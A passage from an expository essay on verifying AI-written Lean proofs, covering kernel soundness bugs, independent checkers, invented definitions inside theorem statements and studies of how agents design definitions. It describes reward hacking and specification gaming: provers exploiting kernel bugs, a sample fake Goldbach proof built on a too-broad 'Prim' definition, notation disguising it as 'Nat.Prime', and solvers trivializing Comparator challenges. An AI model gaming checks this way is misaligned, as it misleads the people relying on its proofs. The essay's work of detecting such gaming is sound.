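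Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains one such attack. At least four versions of the official kernel accepted it, the earliest being 4.28.0.

Several of these bugs involve data types, which, unlike plain definitions, add more than abbreviations to Lean. None of the notices describes a way to prove `False` with a plain definition like Zib. The notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) also state that the three faults from 21 August require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people checking their own work.

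This is less reassuring when the author is an AI system. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found and reported those three faults using the company's internal models, and Patrick Hulin found the one from 22 July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. So AI models can now find soundness bugs, at least when people ask them to look. Training that rewards a prover whenever Lean accepts its output would also reward it for exploiting such a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest available verification during this kind of training.

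Bugs outside Lean's kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success although no theorem had passed the kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of strings.

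### What a second checker adds

Different ways of rechecking a proof protect against different problems. The simplest is to replay the finished declarations through Lean's own kernel, as lean4checker does. This catches declarations that bypassed the kernel, but *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* points out that it does not catch a bug in the kernel, since the same code runs again. In the Kernel Arena test, the affected kernels rebuilt the same faulty recursor when they replayed the proof.

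An independent kernel can catch such a bug, because a false proof has to get past both programs. Slides from Lean (2026) list the official kernel, written in C++, along with nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust and lean4lean in Lean. But writing a checker in a different language doesn't make it fully independent. lean4lean has the July bug because its code for data types is a translation of the official kernel's. nanoda, written separately, did not have that bug, but it accepted the false proof that exploited the check for statements. A false proof can also exploit unrelated bugs in two kernels, as Kumar's "disproof" did when it got past a version of nanoda that was only a week old.

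Two kernels are therefore much better than one, and it helps to keep both up to date and to add a third that was not copied from the others. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) is a good model for this kind of checking. It lists the axioms, then replays all 123,010 declarations that the main theorems depend on, including those from Mathlib, through Lean's kernel from an empty starting point. It also runs comparator, with nanoda as a second kernel. To test the check itself, it changes a constant in the trusted challenge file from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812, and comparator rejects the proof.

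After checks like these, it is reasonable to treat a library as conservative. The remaining doubt is that every kernel used could have a bug that the library happens to exploit.

### The cost of taking definitions out

Unfolding Zib made one lemma slightly longer. With definitions built on other definitions, the growth is much faster:

```text
d1  = a + a
d2  = d1 + d1
d3  = d2 + d2
...
d20 = d19 + d19
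```

Each line doubles the number of copies of a, so d20 unfolds to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies. The definitions fit on half a page.

A proof checker avoids most of this work by unfolding only what it needs. For example, to confirm that d20 equals d19 + d19, it unfolds d20 once, finds the same expression on both sides and stops. *Unit* (2026) describes how various type checkers choose what to unfold. A common rule is to start with the definition that has more layers beneath it, here d20, because the other side may already be written in terms of the next layer down. A user can also mark a definition as opaque, which stops the checker from unfolding it.

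A well-known example is the number 1 in the *Theory of Sets* by Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who tried to build mathematics from a few basic signs. They guessed that writing 1 out in full would take tens of thousands of signs. In 2002 the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that it takes 4,523,659,424,929, plus more than a trillion links to show which signs belong together. The length comes mainly from the way Bourbaki expresses "there exists an x with property P". The phrase abbreviates an expression in which a long term built from P replaces every x in P, so each nested "there exists" multiplies the length. A later edition changed the definition of an ordered pair, which raised the total to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴.

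Removing lemmas can lengthen a proof even more. If each lemma in a chain cites the one before it twice, inserting their proofs doubles the length at every step, as with d1 to d20. The result still contains detours, where the proof establishes a general fact just to apply it to particular cases. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems with short proofs that grow like a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), when these detours are removed too. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits.

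Aksenov and colleagues measured the growth in Mathlib, using a version from October 2025 with about 464,000 entries. They counted three things for each entry. Its wrapped length is the number of tokens in its Lean source. Its depth is the number of layers between it and Lean's core library, along the longest path. Its unwrapped length is its length after every reference is repeatedly replaced with what it refers to, until only items from the core library are left. If an entry refers three times to something with unwrapped length 10 and once to something with unwrapped length 5, its unwrapped length is 35.

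The unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, as in the example with d1 to d20, and Mathlib has about 300 layers. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ items. But the typical wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost any depth, whether near the foundations or 200 layers up.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem for a reader, because they include the proofs of all the intermediate lemmas. To learn what a theorem states, a reader needs to unfold only the definitions in its statement. But the count treats everything in Lean's core library as a single item, although most of it has definitions of its own.

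Asher and Pellegrino applied a similar measure to AI-written libraries, dividing the unwrapped length of an entry by its length in tokens. On a scale where each point means a doubling, Mathlib scores 73 and the human-written PhysLib 201. The four AI-written libraries score between 74 and 166, so by this measure AI systems do not build unusually many or few layers of definitions and lemmas. Many of the layers probably come from Mathlib, since an entry that uses an advanced Mathlib theorem inherits everything that theorem depends on.

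A definition doesn't change what is provable, so we could do without it, but it makes a great difference to a reader. In *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead called definitions "strictly speaking, typographical conveniences". But as the *Notes to Definitions* points out, they also told readers that the definitions were the most important part of the book and deserved the most attention. Mathlib's `isOpenMap_proj`, a fact about vector bundles, takes seven tokens to write and unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ items. Nobody can read that many, so a person who meets an unfamiliar term at such a depth has to learn what it means from its definition and the basic lemmas about it, or take someone else's word for it.

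## Invented definitions inside the statement of a theorem

A strange definition inside a proof leaves the theorem true, but one in the theorem's statement changes what the theorem means. Readers may then believe something nobody has proved, even though every definition is conservative and every proof is complete.

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system that is supposed to prove it writes this:

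```lean
def Prim (p : Nat) : Prop := 1 ≤ p

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q, Prim p ∧ Prim q ∧ n = p + q :=
  ⟨1, n - 1, by unfold Prim; omega, by unfold Prim; omega, by omega⟩
```

The proof splits n into 1 and n − 1. Both are at least 1, so both satisfy `Prim`. Lean accepts the proof without any unusual axioms, and so would every other kernel. With `Prim` unfolded, the theorem states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive numbers. That is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture and resembles it only in the names used.

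A clue in the proof is that it never uses the hypothesis `he` (that n is even). Some odd numbers, such as 11, are not the sum of two primes, so a real proof would have to use evenness.

`Prim` makes the theorem too easy to prove because its definition is too broad and appears in the conclusion. A definition that is too narrow has the same effect when it appears in a hypothesis. If a `Prim` number had to be both prime and a multiple of 4, no number would qualify, and any theorem beginning "for every `Prim` number" would be vacuously true.

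A definition can also contain an assumption. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) defines a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. Theorems about particles can then use this fact without listing it as a hypothesis. This is a normal and convenient way to write Lean, but it could hide the hard part of a theorem. For example, an AI system could define a "nice number" as an even number together with a proof that it is the sum of two primes, and then state as a theorem that every nice number is the sum of two primes.

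A theorem's statement can be misleading even without an invented definition. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), on formalizing a probability textbook, warns that a Lean theorem may cover only a special case of the book's theorem, assume the difficult part as an extra hypothesis, or state only that something exists where the book gives an identity.

### Finding the definitions behind a statement

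A program can find a theorem's statement vocabulary, meaning every definition its statement depends on directly or indirectly, like this:

1. Take the statement after elaboration, when Lean has replaced all notation with the names it stands for and filled in the type-class instances. List the names in it.
2. For each definition or instance on the list, add the names in its type and on its right-hand side. For each data type, add the names in its constructors.
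3. Skip any proof inside a definition. Lean treats two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it makes no difference to the meaning which one the definition contains.
4. Repeat until no new names appear, then cross off everything that comes from a reviewed library.

For the theorem above, this leaves only `Prim`. Now suppose the AI system defines primes properly, but from scratch:

```lean
def Divs (d n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = d * k
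def Triv (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, Divs d n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
def Prim (p : Nat) : Prop := 2 ≤ p ∧ Triv p
```

The text of the theorem's statement stays the same, but there are now three invented definitions to check. Suppose the first line had `d * d` where it should have `d * k`. Then a number would be Prim if it was at least 2 and not a perfect square. The theorem would be easy again, because we can write n = 2m as m + m, or as (m − 1) + (m + 1) when m is a perfect square. The mistake would be in `Divs`, which the statement doesn't mention.

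Notation can disguise an invented term completely:

```lean
local notation "Nat.Prime" => Prim
```

`Nat.Prime` is Mathlib's name for the property of being prime. After this line, Lean reads it as `Prim`, so the theorem can appear to use only Mathlib's vocabulary. An instance can likewise change what a symbol means, as the earlier one did by making addition return its left argument. Because the procedure starts from the elaborated statement, it would list `Prim` in the first case and the custom addition in the second.

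A reader can still misunderstand a reviewed term. Krippendorf and colleagues write kinetic energy as `1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2`, where mass and velocity are real numbers. If an AI system declared them as natural numbers, Lean would use a division that rounds down, so `1 / 2` would be 0 and every particle would have zero kinetic energy. The formula would look the same, and their theorem that kinetic energy is never negative would still hold.

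### When the statement is clean

If no invented names are left, the statement is clean. There is then a simple argument for believing the theorem without reading the rest of the library:

1. The statement uses only reviewed terms, and the reader understands them correctly.
2. Everything the AI system added is conservative over the reviewed library.
3. The checkers that accepted the proof are sound.
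4. Therefore, the theorem holds, whatever the definitions inside the proof mean.

The enlarged library proves the statement because the checkers are sound. The additions are conservative and the statement doesn't mention them, so the reviewed library proves it too. The only remaining assumption is that the reviewed library and Lean's logic are sound.

All three premises are necessary. The `Prim` theorem violates the first, and a false axiom would violate the second. Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture violated the third because it relied on a bug in the kernel.

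In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) gave Claude Code a theorem of Grothendieck's from algebraic geometry to formalize. It states that the cohomology groups of certain spaces vanish above the dimension of the space. They wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only Mathlib definitions, so that the agent could not invent definitions that made it trivially true. The agent then wrote 62 definitions of its own, but even a bad one would not change the theorem's meaning.

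### Comparator and the trusted file

Comparator, which compares a submitted solution with a trusted challenge file, automates most of this argument. According to its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, the guarantee depends on trusting everything the challenge imports.

Henrik Böving, who was developing Comparator, said in the discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) that the tool compares expressions by their form. It therefore rejects a solution that has `∃ r, n = r + r` where the challenge has `Even n`, although Lean treats the two as equal. The solver can fix this just by restating the theorem.

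Comparator can't check that the challenge file states the intended theorem, so it matters who wrote the file. In the same discussion, Rute suggested extracting challenge files automatically from long AI-written proofs, so that people would only have to read a short file. Böving thought this could easily mislead people. For example, a file extracted from the proof that uses `Prim` would contain the wrong definition, `def Prim (p : Nat) : Prop := 1 ≤ p`, and Comparator would find a perfect match. The method is still useful if somebody reads the extracted definitions carefully, but a match doesn't show whether those definitions are right.

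Rute's other suggestion was to rewrite the statement independently and use the original solution to prove it. This is much better when the theorem is short. Anyone who wrote Goldbach's conjecture with `Nat.Prime` would soon find that the `Prim` theorem doesn't help prove it.

The benchmark lean-eval works in a similar way. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, solvers get a challenge file that they are not supposed to edit and a fixed file that connects the challenge to their own proof. The benchmark had already posed the Feit–Thompson theorem, that every finite group of odd order is solvable, before a Lean project proved it in July 2026. Reservoir notes that the benchmark's statement was written independently of the project and in plain Mathlib vocabulary, so the project could check its proof against it.

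A solver can easily exploit a definition that the challenge leaves blank. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the challenge is to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to define a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof immediate. Comparator accepts this because it checks only the name, the type, the axioms and a few technical properties. The documentation therefore requires a further reviewer, possibly a person, in all such cases.

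### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has no invented definitions in its statement. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Mathlib already had a formal version. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, reports that he compiled the proof and successfully ran Comparator on it. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a comparator matched the statement to Mathlib's version.

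The proof has over 13.4 million lines, and TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* puts the number of intermediate theorems at 29,500. Some of them belong to specialised areas such as Fontaine theory, which the proof uses to study symmetries of number systems. If the AI system had defined a concept from one of these areas in a nonstandard way, Fermat's Last Theorem would still hold. The theorem's statement needs no new definitions, so a reader who knows what powers of whole numbers are can check it. The 17-million-line proof that Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes is similar in that Mathlib can already state the Riemann hypothesis.

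The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. A finite group is a finite collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all the others. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains that, by this theorem, every finite simple group is on a list made up of the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 individual groups called sporadic.

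Mathlib has cyclic and alternating groups, so at most 42 entries on the list need definitions: the other sixteen families and the 26 sporadic groups. Some of these families consist of familiar groups of matrices, but others need elaborate constructions, whose supporting definitions also belong to the statement vocabulary. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so nobody can check its definition by listing them.

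*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) had already given such a statement in an earlier version of Lean, with the proofs left out. It defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which give a few generators and the equations they satisfy. For example, one generator r with r³ = 1 gives the group of rotations of a triangle. Presentations can be short, but a wrong exponent may produce an entirely different group, and a reader would probably not notice.

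If Axiom's list left out a simple group, the theorem would be false, and sound checkers would not accept a proof of it. An accepted proof therefore rules out missing groups, including some that are easy to overlook. Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups* notes that many of the families have a few small members that are not simple. One of these exceptions contains a simple group half its size, the Tits group, which a careless definition could omit.

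A definition can describe exactly the right objects and still take the content out of a theorem. For example, a statement of the classification of finite simple groups could define "sporadic group" too broadly, as any finite simple group that belongs to none of the families. Every finite simple group would then be on the theorem's list by pure logic. The definition would pick out the right 26 groups, because the real classification is true, but nobody could learn from the theorem which groups they are.

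There is no sign that Axiom did this, and the scale and detail of the proof make it unlikely. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes 43.1 million lines that follow the published proof, and Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the literature. A trivial theorem would not need so long a proof or those departures. A smaller fault is harder to exclude on this evidence. If the definition of one family were too loose, a difficult case could wrongly count as a member of that family, and the rest of the proof could stay much the same.

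It is less clear who checked the definitions here than for Fermat. Cureton and colleagues say that Lean's kernel checked every logical step, and they credit eight mathematical contributors. These include Nugent, who, like core contributor Ilin, had written about how badly agents choose definitions. Axiom also worked with expert group theorists on the list of errors in the published proof. But an outside reader would need an independent comparison of each listed group with its standard definition, which is different from work on the proof and its errors.

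OpenAI arranged an outside check of its proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five external physicists compared the Lean formalization with the official problem. On November 10, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they said they were satisfied, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. This division of work seems sensible because Lean can check the proof, but only people can judge whether it addresses the right problem.

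Another approach is for people to write the definitions. Garg describes a separate economics library, by Bei and colleagues, in which a human expert in Lean writes the main definitions and statements and a language model helps with the proofs. But this requires people who know both Lean and the subject.

Such people can't easily keep up with projects that translate whole textbooks. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of agents to translate 26 textbooks into definitions and proofs. Ilin and Nugent put the result at over 45,000 declarations. Readers of a textbook want its definitions as well as its theorems, so a clean final theorem is not enough.

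A definition of a complicated object can leave something out in many ways. A scheme is a geometric space assembled from pieces that each come from a ring. A definition that allowed only one piece would give true theorems, but they would not apply to the projective line, which needs two. A smooth manifold is a space covered by maps to ordinary flat space, and these maps must fit together smoothly where they overlap. Without this condition, a function could be smooth according to one map and not according to another. Lean would accept both simplified definitions. Mathlib has full versions of both concepts, so a reviewer who finds a new definition of either should ask why the AI system didn't use Mathlib's.

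### Testing an invented definition

When a statement needs a new definition, people can test the definition as well as read it. The table shows how some tests would work on three wrong definitions of a prime number.

| Test | "at least 1" | "at least 2 and not a square" | "equal to 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 are Prim | passes | passes | fails |
| 1, 4 and 9 are not Prim | fails | passes | passes |
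| There are infinitely many Prim numbers | passes | passes | fails |
| A Prim number that divides ab divides a or b | fails | fails | passes |
| `Prim p` holds exactly when `Nat.Prime p` does | fails | fails | fails |

The simplest tests are examples and non-examples. The non-examples matter as much as the examples, because an overly broad definition passes every test that uses only examples. But the table shows that a few well-known cases may not be enough. Testing 1, 4 and 9 doesn't reveal the error in the middle column, while testing 6 does. For objects like manifolds, even one example can require a long proof, and an AI system might include only the easy ones.

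Formulas can also be checked numerically. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes agents that translate equations from a standard reference work on mathematical functions. The agents write each shared definition once, and every theorem has a tag for the method used to check its fidelity. In the paper's example, a formula for the gamma function, the tag records that a numerical test passed. Such a test can catch a wrong sign or a missing factor. It can't detect when a correct formula is weaker than the one in the source, because the weaker formula also gives the right numbers.

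Proving that a definition has an expected property covers infinitely many cases, but it helps only if likely wrong definitions lack that property. The lemma that sums of Zib numbers are Zib was also true of the multiples of three, and the theorem that kinetic energy is never negative would hold even without the factor of ½ in the formula. Many properties also have the form "every Prim number is ...", which is automatically true if no number is Prim. Such tests should therefore come with at least one example that satisfies the definition.

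Some objects, such as the real numbers, have a set of properties that only they satisfy. Any ordered number system that has no gaps and follows the usual rules of arithmetic is the same as the real numbers, apart from the names of its elements. If an AI system constructs its own real numbers and proves these properties, nobody needs to understand the construction. Proving such properties is the best test when it is available, but it covers only the structure that the properties describe. The AI system could attach a nonstandard notion of closeness to its real numbers, under which every function is continuous, and they would still pass the test.

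To check a definition of the Monster, it would be enough to prove that the defined group is simple and has the right number of elements, because no other simple group has that number. This relies on the existing classification of finite simple groups, and counting the elements of a group given by a presentation could be very hard. A definition of a manifold can't be checked this way because it describes a whole class of spaces.

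The remaining option is to prove that the invented definition is equivalent to an independent one. If the other definition comes from Mathlib, that is enough, because anyone can then restate the theorem with Mathlib's definition in place of the invented one. Otherwise, the value of the proof depends on how independent the two definitions are. Two agents working from the same textbook, or two copies of the same model, could easily leave out the same condition and then prove that their definitions agree. For the finite simple groups, van Doorn's statement would be a good candidate for comparison, because a person wrote it years before the AI systems existed. Someone would have to translate it to the current version of Lean, and the translation would need to be checked too.

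Using a definition also tests it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Tau Ceti, the large AI-written library built on Mathlib, treats AI-written definitions as untrusted at first. Confidence in them grows through adversarial review and as later work builds results on them. Later work is good at exposing definitions that are too narrow, because expected theorems turn out to be false, as would happen if Axiom's list had left out a group. It is worse at exposing definitions that make theorems too easy, since an AI system trying to finish proofs has no incentive to flag one.

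The person who wants to rely on a definition should therefore choose at least some of the tests. An AI system that writes both the definition and the tests will tend to pick tests the definition passes, even without intending to deceive, because it bases both on the same understanding of the concept. It also matters when a statement is checked. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* describes a workflow in which two reviewers other than the author approve each Lean statement before anyone writes its proof. A hash, a short code computed from the text, then reveals any later change to the statement. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) instead describes a workflow in which agents check the final declaration after the proof, against the textbook, the original plan and the history of changes.

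A review can also go out of date when the theorem's statement has not changed. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* requires a new review if anyone modifies a helper lemma or library interface that affects the theorem's meaning. For example, changing one letter in the definition of `Divs` would change what the theorem means without changing its text or the line that defines `Prim`.

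## Whether invented definitions can be built on

Two definitions of the same concept can both be safe and faithful, yet differ greatly in how easy they are to use in later work. That ease of use depends on how well the definition is designed.

### Generality, interface and names

`Zib` covers only natural numbers, while Mathlib's `Even` works for any type with addition, so one lemma about sums applies to integers, polynomials and matrices. A definition can also be too general to be convenient. When the order of addition matters, the sum of two even elements may not be even, because (a + a) + (b + b) need not have the form c + c. Choosing the right level of generality takes some knowledge of what people will want to prove.

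A good definition also comes with a small interface, a set of basic lemmas that let other code use it without unfolding it. Asher and Pellegrino give the real numbers as an example. Mathlib constructs them from sequences of rational numbers, but outside a few files it uses only their characteristic properties, so its developers could replace the construction without breaking the rest of the library.

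Some definitions should be left out. Suppose the AI system had written `def Zib (n : Nat) : Prop := Even n`. Lean's simplifier would not apply its lemmas about `Even` to `Zib`, because it selects lemmas by the form of an expression. Writing `abbrev` instead of `def` would fix this by making Lean treat `Zib` as an abbreviation, but it would be simpler to write `Even n` directly.

### Why a bad definition costs more than a bad proof

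Later theorems use a theorem only through its statement, so anyone can replace an ugly proof without touching anything else. A definition, however, appears in the statement of every theorem about it. Someone who needs a different version has to compare the two and then carry each theorem across. With the original Zib and `Even`, this is as easy as it gets:

```lean
theorem zib_iff_even (n : Nat) : Zib n ↔ Even n := Iff.rfl

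theorem carried {m n : Nat} (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) :=
  (zib_iff_even _).1
    (zib_add ((zib_iff_even m).2 hm) ((zib_iff_even n).2 hn))
```

The first theorem compares the definitions, and the second transfers `zib_add`. Neither contains any new mathematics, but a library with 50 lemmas about Zib would need 50 theorems like the second. If two definitions do not unfold to the same expression, comparing them can take serious work. If the old definition is too narrow, a comparison covers only part of what people need, since lemmas about natural numbers don't prove the corresponding facts about matrices. Ilin and Nugent note that transferring theorems is often harder than starting from scratch.

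Human-written libraries have to change their definitions too. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe how Mathlib uses deprecation to handle changes that break other people's code. An old name keeps working for a while but triggers a warning, so users have more time, though they still have to update their code.

### 62 definitions for one theorem

For their case study, Ilin and Nugent chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which is about sheaves. A sheaf of abelian groups attaches a group to every open region of a space, such as the group of continuous functions on that region. The sheaf has a cohomology group for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the groups above 0 measure obstacles to fitting local data together over the whole space. The theorem states that on a Noetherian space, a kind common in algebraic geometry, every cohomology group with n above the space's dimension is trivial.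 On a curve, for example, only groups 0 and 1 can be nontrivial.

Ilin and Nugent gave their agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, a textbook proof by induction on the dimension to follow. Mathlib lacked several constructions that the proof relies on, so the agent had to define them and prove basic facts about them. In nine active days it produced about 5,000 lines of Lean with no `sorry`. One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing this first version as if it were a contribution to a library. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked through a checklist based on the review for about two weeks, and the same expert reviewed the result.

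The first version had the right overall structure, and Ilin and Nugent call it remarkable that an agent could produce so sophisticated a proof with so little guidance. But they judged only one of its 62 definitions to be well made. It describes how a closed subset sits inside a space. Mathlib already had the counterpart for open subsets, and the agent had probably copied the basic lemmas from there. The other 61 had faults like these:

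- The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space. The concept also makes sense for sheaves of rings and in settings more general than spaces. A library designer would define the general version first and then derive the special case.
- One definition meant roughly "n is less than the dimension of X". This hid an ordinary inequality from the simplifier and gained nothing.
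- `familyMap f` was another name for a Mathlib expression and saved one character of typing.
- `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor` was equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections`. It had nothing to do with cohomology or filtered colimits, and the agent had apparently named it after the place where it first needed it.
- The agent gave Mathlib's notion of height a second name with `def` instead of `abbrev`. Mathlib's theorems about height then did not apply until the agent unfolded the new name, which it did whenever it used it.

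A duplicate like the fourth can cause errors as well as clutter. Suppose someone declares a type-class instance stating that the duplicate respects addition. A later user can prove that the duplicate equals `sheafSections` and replace one with the other, but Lean may then reject the next step because the instances attached to the two names do not unfold to the same expression. Ilin and Nugent say this leads to some of the most confusing errors in Lean.

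### What the revision fixed

The agents did well on requests with a clear end point. They renamed files and generalized every theorem that the reviewer had listed. For example, several theorems covered only short exact sequences (a standard way of relating three sheaves) that arose in one particular way. The theorems were true for any short exact sequence, so the agents removed the restriction. Elsewhere the agent had set out to prove that x = y but proved only "if x = 0, then y = 0", which was all its proof needed. The agents fixed these cases too, even when that meant changing a lot of other code. But when the reviewer asked them to find more theorems to generalize, they made only a few artificial changes.

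The interfaces improved somewhat. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but no basic lemmas about it, and in the first version the agent kept unfolding the definition. After the review, the agent collected the facts about cohomology in one file, which made the later proofs much cleaner. But it added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A human designer would look for a few properties from which the rest follow. The agents did better with dimension, which is a much simpler concept.

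The agents' choice of definitions did not noticeably improve. Ilin and Nugent think this is because a good definition depends on later work that doesn't exist yet. An agent can't check whether a definition will suit an unwritten theorem the way it can check whether it has renamed a file. The agents also ran an automatic loop that shortened the code. This removed real redundancy, but as with the compression systems, shorter code was only a rough guide to better design.

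This evidence comes from one project, whose only reviewer was an author who knew which version was which. There is also no human baseline, and a person's first draft might contain many poor definitions, though 61 out of 62 seems unlikely. The agent's initial task was to prove the theorem, so its narrow definitions were partly a sensible response to that task. That does not excuse the second version, because the review had explicitly criticized the definitions by then.

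Others have found much the same. In case studies on numerical software, *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents were good at local proofs once experts had settled the overall design, but unreliable at producing the design. *Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)* (2026) describes a topology proof that Codex wrote for the proof assistant Agda. The raw code does not yet meet the contribution standards of agda-unimath, the library it builds on.

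A more structured procedure can improve the design of lemmas. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu et al., 2026) revises a finished proof in four stages. It finds fragments that might be reusable, designs general lemmas based on them, proves the lemmas, and rewrites the original proof to use them. On 96 machine-written proofs of competition problems, a model judge gave its lemma statements an average score of 4.14, compared with 3.46 for Claude Code with a standard set of refactoring instructions. The judge agreed with a human review on which version was better in 21 of 28 cases. But the system adds declarations without changing existing ones, so it could not have repaired the agent's definitions in the Grothendieck project.

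### Testing definitions with later statements

Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that AI systems should formalize whole theories instead of isolated statements. In a field that no library covers, most of the work is building the definitions that the theorems need. They point out that no benchmark for this existed.

Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026), in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, introduced one called ReuseBench. It covers eight theories that Mathlib mostly lacks:

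- mixing times of Markov chains
- random walks on graphs
- the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism
- covering numbers and singular values
- error-correcting codes
- symmetric polynomials
- entropy and Ruzsa distance
- the price of anarchy in game theory

Each theory has between 9 and 20 definitions. It also has five layers of later statements: basic properties, textbook exercises, intermediate lemmas, core results and research-level results. Altogether there are 102 definitions and 410 later statements. The test works like this:

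1. A model receives the informal definitions of a theory and writes them in Lean, along with some helper lemmas.
2. An agent that always runs on GPT 5.6 Sol states the later results in Lean, one layer at a time. It does not prove them.
3. Sometimes a definition forces the agent to rewrite it, wrap it in another definition or state a result unfaithfully. The agent has to declare each such workaround, and a program measures which statements it affects.
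4. The set of definitions counts as compatible only if no statement in any layer needed a workaround.

Suppose a model defines a Markov chain as a process whose states are the numbers from 0 to k − 1. This definition is enough to prove many basic properties. But in a theorem about card shuffling, the states are the possible orders of the deck. The model would have to number these orders or rewrite the definition to allow any finite set of states.

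Five models each wrote two sets of definitions for every theory, or 16 sets per model. They did this once from the original textbook text and once from a cleaned version. The table shows the share of sets compatible with all the later statements.

| Model | Original text | Cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 43.8% | 81.2% |
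| GPT 5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| All | 40.0% | 77.5% |

This standard is strict because a theory has about 51 later statements on average, and a single workaround makes the whole set fail. The results also depend heavily on the theory. In three of the eight theories, all ten sets written from the original text failed.

With the original text, 6.4% of the basic properties needed a workaround, compared with 11% to 15% of the statements in each later layer. So a definition can work well at first and cause problems only after other code depends on it, when it is harder to change.

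The cleaned text helps because textbooks leave a lot unsaid. A book might define a random walk as moving to a random neighbour of the current vertex without saying what happens at a vertex that has no neighbours. Readers can work this out, but a Lean definition has to cover the case. Pan and colleagues filled such gaps with the later layers in mind. The 77.5% therefore relies on some hindsight, which people formalizing a new theory would not have. It does show that models can write usable definitions when someone has already worked out the details.

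Even the 40% is much better than one good definition in 62, but the two studies measured different things. The concepts in ReuseBench came from a textbook, whereas the agent in the Grothendieck project had to decide which ones to define. ReuseBench also misses many of the faults the expert complained about. It doesn't detect unnecessary names, because they don't require workarounds, or missing basic lemmas, because the agent never has to prove the later results.

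### Finding bad definitions early

Pan and colleagues propose definition grounding. After each layer, a model judges whether the definitions will support later work, and if not, the system revises or replaces them. They tested this judging step on 80 sets of definitions, 50 compatible and 30 incompatible. GPT 5.6 Sol judged each set five times.

When the judge was given only the definitions, it was right 65% of the time, barely better than the 62.5% it would have got by approving every set. A majority vote of its five verdicts rejected 21 of the 30 bad sets but also 18 of the 50 good ones. When it was also given the basic properties stated in Lean, without proofs, its accuracy rose to 85%. It still rejected only about 22 of the bad sets but, judging from the reported precision, no more than about two of the good ones. Giving it further layers did not make it more accurate.

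Writing a set of definitions cost $4.32 on average, and stating the basic properties and running the judge five times added $0.48, or about 11%.

Some of this improvement comes from detecting existing problems rather than predicting later ones. If a definition had already needed a workaround in the basic properties, the judge could find it in the code, and that alone made the set incompatible. Detecting these problems is still useful before anyone builds four more layers on top.

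A bigger problem is that models do almost all the judging. GPT 5.6 Sol states the later results, reports its own workarounds and then serves as the judge, so its judgments may match the labels partly because both reflect the same model's tendencies. Pan and colleagues examined 20 of the reported workarounds by hand and confirmed that each came from a real defect or a poor choice in the definitions. This suggests there were few false alarms, but it does not show how many workarounds the agent failed to report. They also did not test whether the system can repair a definition that the judge has rejected, and repairing definitions is what the agents in the Grothendieck project did worst.

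### Archives for agents

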